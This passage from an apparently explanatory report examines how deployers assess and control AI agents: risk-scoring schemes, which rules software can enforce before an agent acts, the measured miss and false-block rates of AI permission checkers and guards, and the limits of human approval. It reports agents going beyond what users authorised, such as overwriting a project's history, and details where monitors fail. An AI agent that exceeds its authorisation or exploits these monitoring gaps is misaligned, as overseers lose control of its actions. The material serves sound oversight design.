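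A different set of invented points could change the level, but the official maximums limit how far the impact answers can raise it by themselves. Those answers are worth at most 52 points, so a system that scores less than 34 in the other five areas cannot reach Level III, whatever its answers about impact. A system with full marks for both impact and type of decision, and none elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%. That would place it at Level II even though its effects are irreversible, permanent and very severe. This is an extreme case, because real systems would nearly always score some points in other areas.

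The directive calls for the department to review its assessment whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. With an agent, that change might be the addition of a single tool, and the person who adds it may not think of it as a new function.

Some Canadian departments have dealt with refusals more directly. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) for social insurance numbers describes automation that will not reject an application, because an officer reviews every potential rejection. The same department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for student loan repayment assistance describes checking some applications against tax records. If the two don't match, the borrower has to send supporting documents, and the department then evaluates the application as usual. The grant agent could similarly have an approval gate on refusals only. It is obvious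 from the tool list that the agent needs this gate, whatever its total score.

### Singapore's factors for impact and likelihood

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, treats impact and likelihood separately and lists factors to consider instead of assigning points.

The factors for impact include how much error the domain and the particular use can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or external systems, whether it can change a system or only read from it, and how easily someone could reverse its changes. The factors for likelihood include how complex the task is and how freely the agent chooses its own steps, since an agent that follows a set procedure is more predictable.

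For the grant agent, the new tool changes the answers on write access, reversibility and tolerance for error, but it does not necessarily change the likelihood of a mistake. If the agent refuses only applicants whose income is above a fixed limit, the task may even be simpler than drafting a good letter. An assessor who looked mainly at the agent's sophistication could miss the increase in potential harm, but the question about write access makes it hard to miss. Canada's questionnaire covers connections to other IT systems, but not whether the system can change what is in them.

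Assessing impact and likelihood separately also helps deployers choose controls. Removing a tool or capping its use limits the impact, while a fixed procedure makes mistakes less likely. But Singapore's framework has no rule for combining the factors, so an agent with high impact and low likelihood could reasonably get an approval gate from one deployer and a monthly audit from another.

### MI9's index of agency

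Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, took a third approach. Most of them worked in the department of Barclays that manages the risk of the bank's models. Their Agency-Risk Index scores the agent's own capabilities in three dimensions, each with four criteria:

- *Autonomy*: planning over several steps, managing goals, coordinating tools and other resources, and authority to decide.
- *Adaptability*: changing strategy, learning from results, responding to new surroundings, and adjusting to the people or systems it deals with.
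- *Continuity*: memory, continued operation across sessions, complexity of its internal state, and accumulated knowledge.

The assessor gives each criterion a score $s_{d,c}$ from 0 to 3. On authority to decide, for example, 0 means that a person approves every action, and 3 means that the agent decides fully by itself and reports afterwards. The assessor turns the four scores in each dimension into one figure between 0 and 1, then averages the three figures:

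$$D_d = \frac{s_{d,1} + s_{d,2} + s_{d,3} + s_{d,4}}{12}, \qquad \text{index} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3}{3}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension, $c$ is the criterion and $D_d$ is the dimension's figure. Wang and colleagues say they weight the dimensions equally because each calls for a different kind of oversight. Weighting the individual criteria equally would give the same index, since every dimension has four criteria. The index is therefore the total score divided by 36.

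| Tier | Index | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, basic agency | up to 0.25 | 0–9 |
| 2, semi-agentic | above 0.25, up to 0.50 | 10–18 |
| 3, highly capable | above 0.50, up to 0.75 | 19–27 |
| 4, fully agentic | above 0.75 | 28–36 |

The system monitors agents in higher tiers more often and restrains them more aggressively for the same violation. The mildest restraint is extra monitoring, with human checkpoints for high-risk decisions. Stronger restraints block new plans and take away tools, and the strongest isolates the agent in an environment where its tool calls have no real effect.

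Suppose the grant agent scores 7 out of 36 when it only drafts letters, which gives an index of 0.19. Full authority to refuse students would raise one criterion from 0 to 3, bringing the total to 10 and the index to 0.28, just inside Tier 2. If the agent still had to pass unusual cases to an officer, that criterion would score 2 and the index would be exactly 0.25. The agent would then stay in Tier 1 even though it could refuse most students. A change in decision authority can move the index by at most 3/36, or about 0.08, which is a third of the width of a tier.

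A tutoring chatbot that adapts well and has an excellent memory could score full marks for adaptability and continuity but zero for autonomy. Its index would be 0.67, which puts it in Tier 3, well above the agent that refuses grants. The index doesn't account for what the tools do, whom they affect, or whether anyone can undo the result.

Wang and colleagues present the index as a measure of how much oversight an agent's capabilities call for. A separate example table rates the context by the money at risk (under $10,000, up to $100,000, or more), the difficulty of recovery, the legal rules that apply, the importance to the business and the time pressure. Each organisation has to decide how to combine that table with the tier. Most of the judgement about harm would have to happen at this step, which is the least developed part of the method.

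The paper's evaluation doesn't settle whether the index works, because it doesn't test whether agents in Tier 3 cause more harm than agents in Tier 1. Over 1,033 synthetic scenarios, the full monitoring system detected 99.8% of violations and prevented about 58% of attempted ones. Google's Gemini models generated the scenarios and the logs and also judged the results. One example in the paper gives a customer support agent an index of 0.71, but with whole-number scores the nearest possible values are 0.69 and 0.72, which is a small sign that nobody has used the formula much.

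### What a single total can hide

The weights in any such total are policy choices, and equal weights, as in MI9, are just as arbitrary. In an earlier version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questions about the system itself were worth nothing, and they are now worth 17 points. Questions about data were worth more than questions about impact in that version, by 44 points to 42 out of 126, and they still are. That might suit a department mainly worried about privacy or bias, but it suits agents less well, because an agent can do a great deal of damage with ordinary data, such as a name and an account number.

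Canada's rule for missing information makes the problem worse, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never looked into how an agent might fail can then get a lower score than one that has looked and found a problem. For rare, extreme failures, which are the hardest to foresee, choosing the highest score would make more sense.

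The more basic problem is that a total lets a low score on one dimension cancel a dangerous score on another. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) objects to this and recommends that banks keep a profile with a separate entry for each kind of risk. The paper comes from the research lab of the bank Santander and is mainly about how lending agents that each pass their own checks can still discriminate as a group. Its profile includes the three dimensions of MI9 and adds seven more: materiality (roughly, how much is at stake), how critical the agent's tools are, regulatory sensitivity, exposure to the outside world, security risk, reversibility, and sensitivity to protected attributes such as ethnicity.

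A bank may still summarise part of the profile in one number, but certain entries have to stay visible as hard gates. These are access to payments, effects on customers that regulation protects, security exposure, and the right to take irreversible actions. Low values elsewhere should not offset them. If $x_j$ is the agent's score on entry $j$, $w_j$ its weight, and $t$ and $t_j$ are thresholds, the two rules for applying strong controls are

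$$\text{total:}\quad \sum_j w_j x_j \geq t \qquad\qquad \text{hard gates:}\quad x_j \geq t_j \ \text{ for at least one gate } j$$

Under the rule with hard gates, the grant agent changes status as soon as it can refuse students, assuming a public grant is treated as seriously as a regulated bank product. The source of its data and the quality of the department's consultation cannot change that. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would also treat the new tool as a formal increase in authority, which would need documented human approval, a time limit, a way to roll it back and, where the stakes are material, independent validation. A successful year of drafting letters could support the case for the upgrade, but the agent would not gain the new power automatically.

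The paper gives no thresholds for the profile's gates, and its two simulations test other ideas. If any access to payments counted, an agent that can spend five euros on stationery would face the same controls as one that can empty the company's account, and deployers would soon look for ways around the rule. A bank would have to set a threshold for each gate, which would be partly arbitrary, as weights are. But the choice would be visible, and an assessor could see which entry had triggered the controls. That entry could also help determine which control to use, such as a cap or an approval requirement for payments above a certain amount, or a list of permitted recipients for exposure to outside systems.

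Canada may once have been closer to this approach. An early proposal, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, scored five areas separately. The current tool still shows the points for each area, but only the overall percentage determines the level.

### Who does the scoring, and would others agree?

In Canada, the department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire. It may have reason to understate the harm, because a lower level means less work and it may have a backlog to clear and a contract already signed. Two safeguards are publication, which lets journalists and affected groups read the answers, and expert review. The Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* has reviewers check whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancies point to a different level.

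Whether a system needs peer review depends on the score that the review is supposed to check. According to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, only systems at Levels II to IV must undergo one. A department that underestimates the risk just enough to reach Level I therefore avoids the outside expert who might have noticed the error. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system, under an older version of the tool, show a raw score of 30 and Level I. That score may well be right, but neither peer review nor notice was required.

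The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that reviewed the Canadian process, found that the quality of assessments varies and that agencies do not have to work with the Treasury Board's team. It also warned that a wrong or misread score can add risk. Young and Kneese (2025) ask in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* how organisations respond to the evidence an assessment produces. Even an honest assessment doesn't help much if the deployer has already decided to launch.

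There is very little evidence on whether two assessors would give the same agent the same score. Wang and colleagues report no such test for their index. The Secretariat has written a guide to make answers to its questionnaire more consistent, according to its wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, but the guide's existence doesn't show how consistent the answers are. In the grant example, a second assessor who rated the effects on rights and on health as high instead of moderate would raise the score by two points, which is enough to change the level.

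Assessors would probably agree more often about hard gates, because many of them rest on facts. Anyone can check an agent's permissions to see whether it can send a refusal or a payment, but whether a refusal has a "moderate" or a "high" effect on someone's dignity is largely a matter of opinion. Where a method depends on opinion, a deployer can have two people score the agent separately. If they disagree on the level, the stricter one should apply until they find out why.

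## Which obligations can software enforce before an agent acts?

A runtime control can add little protection even when a deployment could cause serious harm. Suppose a company lets an agent choose suppliers and place orders. Software can check each order against a list of approved firms and block any order to a firm that is not on it. But there is no similar check for whether the agent ranks small firms unfairly, because each ranking may look reasonable on its own.

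### Koch's six criteria

Koch proposes six criteria for deciding whether an obligation suits enforcement while the agent runs.

- *Timing of harm.* Checking beforehand is worth most when the harm happens together with the action, as with a payment to a thief. If the harm is a pattern that emerges over months, a check on one action can't find it.
- *Observability before the action.* The software needs the relevant facts when the agent makes its request. It can read the amount and the account number, but it cannot know whether the goods will arrive broken.
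- *Determinacy of the rule.* "No order above €5,000 without approval" gives the same answer whoever applies it. "No excessive orders" does not.
- *Need for judgement.* Some decisions require social or ethical judgement, such as whether an applicant's hardship is exceptional. Software handles these badly even when the rule itself is short and clear.
- *Reversibility.* The harder a mistake is to undo, the stronger the case for stopping it in advance. If staff can correct it the next day, an audit may be enough.
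- *Clarity of evidence.* The records should show what the control decided and whose action it was.

Koch calls these criteria heuristics and gives them no weights or pass mark. They also mix how much a deployer needs to intervene early, which depends on timing and reversibility, with whether software can do it, which depends on observability, determinacy and judgement. Refusing a disability benefit is an awkward case because it is hard to undo and also takes judgement.

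Koch's default is to pass ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person. Software can't determine whether a refusal is justified, but it can hold the refusal letter until an authorised officer approves it. This enforces the officer's approval, which is a weaker obligation than requiring the refusal to be justified, and how much weaker depends on the officer.

### From an obligation to a control

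Before scoring an obligation, Koch rewrites it as a "control tuple", a fixed list of seven items. For the rule about approved suppliers, the list looks roughly like this.

| Item | Approved-supplier rule |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The procurement agent |
| Type of action | Creating a purchase order |
| What the action affects | An order with a particular supplier |
| Condition | The supplier is on the approved list |
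| Decision | Allow or deny |
| Evidence | A signed record of the decision |
| Accountable owner | The procurement department |

For other rules, the decision could be to escalate the action, rewrite it or only log it. Filling in the list quickly shows whether an obligation is too vague. For example, "treat suppliers fairly" is too vague to write a condition for in the fourth row.

Koch applies the method to an agent that searches catalogues, compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. The company in the example has five requirements.

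| Requirement | Suitability for runtime enforcement | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | High | A check against the list before the agent creates an order |
| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval | High | An approval gate |
| The agent reaches only the systems it needs | High to medium | Narrow credentials, plus checks on particular tools |
| Supplier ranking stays fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Careful design of the ranking, regular audits, human review of exceptions |
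| Staff can trace and replay every change | Medium to high | Recording during the run, review afterwards |

Software could enforce parts of the fourth requirement by rejecting any ranking that omits an approved supplier who sent a quote, or that lacks a written explanation. Those checks seem worth having, but a ranking could pass both and still be unfair. A company that called these two checks its "fairness control" would be narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic, which Koch warns against.

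The €5,000 rule also has a gap, though it looks much easier to enforce. If the agent orders €3,000 worth of laptops on Monday and another €3,000 worth on Tuesday, neither order needs approval. The total is €6,000, which is probably more than the company meant the agent to spend without approval.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

To enforce a limit on total spending, the software has to count Monday's order when it checks Tuesday's. Kaptein and colleagues argue that if a violation depends on an agent's earlier steps, only a check during the run that takes those steps into account can enforce the rule. Instead of rereading the whole history each time, the software can enforce most rules by keeping a few running values, such as the total spent, whether someone has given approval, and the most sensitive data the agent has read so far.

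One of their rules uses the last of these values to stop data leaks. Each data source has a sensitivity level. When the agent tries to send something outside the organisation, the rule calculates a score by dividing the highest level the agent has read by the top of the scale. If the accounts agent has read the payroll file, at level 4 out of 5, and then tries to email a supplier, the score is 0.8. If it had read only a price list at level 1, the same email would score 0.2.

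When several rules apply to one action, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores $\pi_j$ into a single figure:

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If a second rule gives the email a score of 0.5, the combined score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5), or 0.9. Ten rules that each give 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65, so a company that keeps adding mild rules may leave its agents able to do very little. The scores are meant as probabilities, but in the software that Kaptein and colleagues describe they only indicate how serious a concern is. Nobody has yet checked them against actual violation rates.

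Software can enforce some rules only if it keeps a record across several agents. In one of the paper's examples, a financial institution keeps an information barrier between its advisory side, which sees confidential deals, and its trading side. An advisory agent reads data on a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, but together they may have breached the barrier. To prevent this, the software has to record which side's data each agent has accessed and block any later step that involves the other side.

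Rules about earlier steps are often quite mundane. In *LEANGUARD*'s customer-service tests, 411 of the 1,702 calls that the checkpoint stopped came too early or out of order. Mostly the agent had tried to act before confirming who the customer was or before reading the relevant record. (164 of the 411 broke only rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy.)

### What theory shows about the limits

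In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program and stops it when necessary can enforce only "safety properties", meaning rules for which every violation is complete by some definite step. "Never pay an unapproved supplier" is a safety property because the violation is complete once the agent sends the money. The monitor can't enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the confirmation could always come later, so there is no step at which the agent has definitely broken the rule.

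*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a result about agents with tools, for a gate that decides whether to allow each irreversible action before it happens and never interferes with an agent that is following the rules. Given correct facts, such a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties for which it can keep the necessary records. For example, it can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a rule that the agent sends nothing after the user withdraws access.

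The gate can't enforce a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation. Once it lets a payment through, it can't get the money back if no confirmation follows, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have sent one. A different kind of monitor could enforce the rule by holding the payment until the confirmation is ready, but that changes the order of events.

Many duties come after the action. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* gives the examples of logging access to regulated data within 60 seconds and telling the head of security about newly installed software. Its system permits the action, records the duty with a deadline, and alerts someone if the agent misses it, but by then the software is already installed. A deployer that wants prevention has to restate the duty as a condition that a gate can enforce before an action,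 for instance by requiring the notice before the installation or by blocking the next payment until the agent has confirmed the last one.

Ray's result depends heavily on the condition "given correct facts". The rule "Never email personal data to anyone outside the approved list" has the right form, but a model usually has to judge whether an email contains personal data, and it will sometimes be wrong. Ray applies a standard result from statistics to this kind of guard. Once a deployer decides what share of violations it will tolerate missing, the guard must wrongly block at least a certain share of harmless actions. Adjusting the threshold or combining several guards cannot lower that minimum if they all use the same information.

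Small miss rates add up over a long run, just as an agent's own small error rates do. If an agent proposes a violation on a share $q$ of its calls, and the guard misses a share $\beta$ of those, the chance that at least one gets through in $H$ calls is

$$1 - (1 - q\beta)^H$$

provided that the calls are independent. With violations on 1% of calls and a guard that misses 5% of them, the chance over 1,000 calls is about 39%. A check that compares an amount with a cap has no comparable error rate, as long as the amount and the cap are correct. It is therefore worth some effort to restate an obligation in terms of recorded facts.

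Deployers also have a reason to keep their rules simple. Ray proves that, in a sufficiently rich rule language, no program can determine for every set of rules whether it will ever block anything. Caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions can be written in a simpler language, for which software can check this.

### How reliable automatic safeguards are

Safeguards do well on rules that software can apply to recorded facts, as *LEANGUARD*'s customer-service results showed. But *LEANGUARD* covers only the part of each policy that software can enforce on tool calls. It doesn't check the agent's replies, so it can't stop it from giving a customer harmful advice. Nian and colleagues report that a checkpoint called Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

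Results are much more mixed when a model has to judge whether an action is acceptable. Four publications allow a comparison. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tests the model that checks actions in the company's coding agent, using 10,000 ordinary tool calls by staff and 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test that used 1,053 clearly dangerous commands.

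*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests the permission checkers in three commercial products. Its 372 cases include jobs where the user's permission covers only certain targets, such as cancelling a task or cleaning up old files, as well as office and banking tasks with planted instructions. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares its own guard, TS-Guard, with other models on labelled tool calls. The percentages for wrongly blocked calls in the last two rows are calculated from the accuracy and detection rates it reports.

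| Checker and test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, staff use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, clearly dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Claude Code, 372-case test | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex, 372-case test | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code, 372-case test | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |
| TS-Guard, labelled calls | 11% of 352 | 7% of 868 |
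| GPT-4o as guard, same calls | 0% of 352 | 62% of 868 |

The three products checked their own agents' actions, so the figures don't rank them fairly, and 24 harmful actions is a small sample. Still, the gap between 11% and 54% for Claude Code is large. The most likely explanation is that recognising a dangerous command is easier than working out whether the user has permitted it. Similarly, in most of the misses Anthropic examined from its own checker, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly inferred the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's history.

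Koch's criteria would lead us to expect this, since the extent of the user's permission is often neither written down nor visible to the software. Deployers can partly fix that by stating explicitly what the permission covers, which improves the checks, as the title of the three-product study indicates.

Anthropic's checker illustrates the trade-off between missing overeager actions and blocking ordinary ones. A fast filter missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding a second stage that reasons about the calls the filter flags cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic chose to use both stages for a coding tool that people use all day. A bank might reasonably accept more wrongful blocks on large transfers in exchange for fewer misses.

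An overall accuracy figure doesn't show this choice. In Mou and colleagues' comparison, one guard model built to moderate text classified about 71% of the tool calls correctly but caught only 6 of the 352 harmful ones. It scored well because most of the calls were safe.

Ray tried to guarantee a limit on misses for 23 models acting as judges. At a 5% limit, every judge had to block everything. At 10%, one of the better models still blocked 78% of harmless requests. The judges saw only short instructions without the surrounding context, which probably made the task harder than in a real deployment.

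Other measurements also show that checkers miss threats and raise false alarms. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing of Anthropic's checker that found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the checker's scope. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged about 70% of attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. *StepGuard* (2026) analyzes one guard's 307 false alarms and finds that in 79 of them, the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely.

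Koch summarises two earlier benchmarks that showed serious weaknesses in the models themselves. In Agent-SafetyBench, none of the tested agents scored above 60% for safety. In WebGuard, leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are better as background than as estimates for current agents.

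*ToolSafe* reports the most encouraging result. Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average when the guard explained its objection to the agent instead of ending the task. Under prompt injection, agents also completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks, presumably because the feedback brought them back to the user's request.

### Delay, wrongful blocks and lost work

Software that applies fixed rules adds little delay. The engine in *Deontic Policies* reaches a decision in under 10 milliseconds, and 99% of Aegis's checks took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while the agent's model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Guards that are themselves models can be slower. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested two such guards, in eight variants, on agents that act in physical settings. The guarded agents took between 0.91 and 2.22 times as long as an unguarded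 agent.

Wrongful blocks matter more. In the same benchmark, the agent completed 61.9% of harmless tasks without a guard, 59.2% with the least intrusive guard, and 45.2% with a guard that raised false alarms on 26.8% of harmless instructions. The damage also depends on what happens after a block. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach, so a wrongful block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

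Ray measured how guards affect attacks and task success in live runs, with 949 episodes for each setting. A strict guard blocked 78% of calls. It cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but also cut task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter guard blocked 12% of calls and hardly affected task success, but its reduction in attacks, to 3.2%, was not statistically significant. Some attacks succeeded only when a guard was present, because a block changes what the agent does next. Deployers therefore have to test a guard with the agent running, since scoring it on recorded calls alone can't predict its effect.

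With fixed rules, most of the lost work may come from the permissions a deployer withholds. On *LEANGUARD*'s customer-service tasks, success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent was told only that an action was refused, and to 70.9% when it was also told why. In a separate test across seven areas of work, agents could read records but not change anything, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where the tasks rarely required changes, it stayed at about 75%. A deployer that withholds permission for every change will lose most of an agent's value if the agent's job is to make changes, but very little if it mainly looks things up.

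## Does human approval make other runtime controls unnecessary?

An approval gate may avoid losing this work, because the agent can still propose any change, but the person approving it can lack the relevant facts or the time to read them. Many organisations still conclude that a deployment is safe enough if someone approves what the agent does. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* quotes a similar description of the Bank of England's approach: "It's a copilot, not an autopilot, there's a human somewhere in the loop."

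### What a signature changes in law

Under the EU AI Act, an officer's signature has very little effect on how a system is classified, because only the intended purpose decides whether the system matches a listed use, as paragraph 70 of the European Commission's draft guidelines confirms. Under paragraph 71, a provider relying on the exemption in Article 6(3) may cite the officer's part in the work as evidence that the agent's own task is narrow or preparatory. An agent that organises papers for an officer who then reads them might qualify, but one that recommends refusal probably would not, even if nothing happens until the officer clicks a button. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

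Article 14 of the Act, on the oversight of high-risk systems, requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a person's involvement can take a decision outside the rule. That gives companies a reason to add an approver, even if the approver does little.

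The SCHUFA case limits this tactic. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, gave a lender negative information about a woman called OQ in the judgment, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) read "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated this score automatically. The score's effect on OQ, the loan applicant, depended on how banks used it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low, so the CJEU treated the score itself as a decision.

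Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the ruling depended heavily on that finding of fact and could have been different if banks had often lent to people with low scores. The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. In a passage that Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes, it warned that companies could circumvent Article 22 if only the bank's act counted as the decision. The applicant would then have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

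The ruling did not ban credit scoring. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

If a software company runs an agent that recommends whether a bank should lend, and the bank's officers approve almost every recommendation, the recommendation itself may be the automated decision under SCHUFA. This is less certain if the bank runs the agent itself, because the bank can then explain the result and the gap in protection is smaller. In both cases the approval log matters legally, because a bank whose officers overturn only one recommendation in a thousand will have trouble showing that the officers make the decisions.

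Some newer laws define the human role more precisely. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Under California's rules on automated decision-making, the person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it alongside other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. These tests are better than requiring only a signature, but they can't ensure that the person is paying attention. Neither can Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision at Level III.

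### How well people review

Experiments on automation bias give good reason to worry that people will approve an agent's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. One group received sound suggestions in every case, and the other received suggestions with planted errors in three of the six. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, even though the doctors were free to ignore the suggestions.

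Experience makes human reviewers less likely to accept an AI's mistakes, but not enough to make other controls unnecessary. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

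Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with and without advice from simulated AI models. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

These experiments may exaggerate the problem, since no real patient or applicant was affected and participants had little to lose. They may also understate it, because the experiments included frequent errors, while errors in real work are usually rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images that resembled luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An approver whose agent is nearly always right is also looking for something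 rare.

Figures from real agents are harder to interpret. In its account of Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests and described approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. But a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. If 99% of an agent's requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them. To find out whether people are reading the requests, a deployer needs to know how often they approve harmful ones.

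Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users auto-approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting when needed. That is reasonable for code that a programmer can restore, but an interruption may come too late if the agent has already sent a payment.

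Human approval can become nominal, as it did at the health insurer Cigna. Its software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnoses on an approved list, and company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum).

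That amounts to about 100 hours of medical review. One minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. A patient could still be left with the bill. The software was a fairly simple matching system, not an AI agent, but it produced denials far faster than anyone could read them. An agent could easily do the same.

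### The regulators' doubts, and the case for people

Financial regulators have begun to question human approval as a general safeguard. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for finance, suggested that retaining overall accountability mattered more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). Accountability determines who must answer for a bad payment but, like an audit, doesn't prevent the payment.

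Firms have similar doubts. Participants in three roundtables with banks and insurers saw agentic AI as a challenge to the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more testing, monitoring and guardrails around what the whole system does (Bank of England, 2026). Members of the bank's advisory group on AI also thought that keeping a person in the loop could become strained (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Some of these firms would presumably save money by employing fewer reviewers, but the evidence on automation bias supports their doubts.

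The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance of June 2026 (FSB) still includes human approval among the forms of meaningful oversight, which it distinguishes from a "tick-the-box" exercise. These forms range from approval of every decision to periodic intervention and a kill switch. The guidance gives health insurance claims as an example of where a person might approve every decision, because accuracy matters more there than speed. The Cigna case shows how little such a rule achieves if nobody makes sure reviewers have enough time.

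Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the final guidance, published in October, calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. The board also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that they may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for approval because a manager can usually trust a colleague who has done good work for a year with a slightly different task, but an agent's good record is much weaker evidence that it can be trusted with such a change.

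The best argument for keeping people involved is that they are still the best judges of many ambiguous cases. A benefits officer can call a claimant whose documents conflict. A programmer who asked an agent to "clean up the PR" knows what the request covered, which an automatic checker has to infer.

Research on joint decisions supports this argument only for some decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. But when people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. Deployers should therefore send people the cases where they know or can find out something the software can't. A human check on whether €5,200 is more than €5,000 mainly adds a chance of error.

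### How much a reviewer can read

Consider an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day. If $N$ is the number of decisions, $q$ the share sent for approval, $t$ the minutes needed for a proper review and $h$ the minutes one person can spend reviewing each day, the number of reviewers needed is

$$n = \frac{N\,q\,t}{h}$$

rounded up. The table assumes that each person can review for six hours a day, which is probably generous for work that requires close attention.

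| | 2% sent for approval | 50% sent for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 20 | 500 |
| Total time at 5 minutes each | 1 hour 40 minutes | 41 hours 40 minutes |
| Reviewers needed at 5 minutes each | 1 | 7 |
| Reviewers needed at 10 minutes each | 1 | 14 |
| Time per request with only one reviewer | 18 minutes | 43 seconds |

With one reviewer, sending half the decisions for approval could stop fewer mistakes than sending a small, well-chosen set. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 decisions are harmful. A good trigger selects 20 decisions, including 8 of the harmful ones, and a reviewer with 18 minutes for each catches 90% of those 8, so the gate stops about 7 harmful decisions. If a broader trigger selects 500 decisions, including all 10 harmful ones, but a reviewer with 43 seconds for each catches only half of the 10, the gate stops 5. The hurried reviewer would have to catch at least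 72% to do as well.

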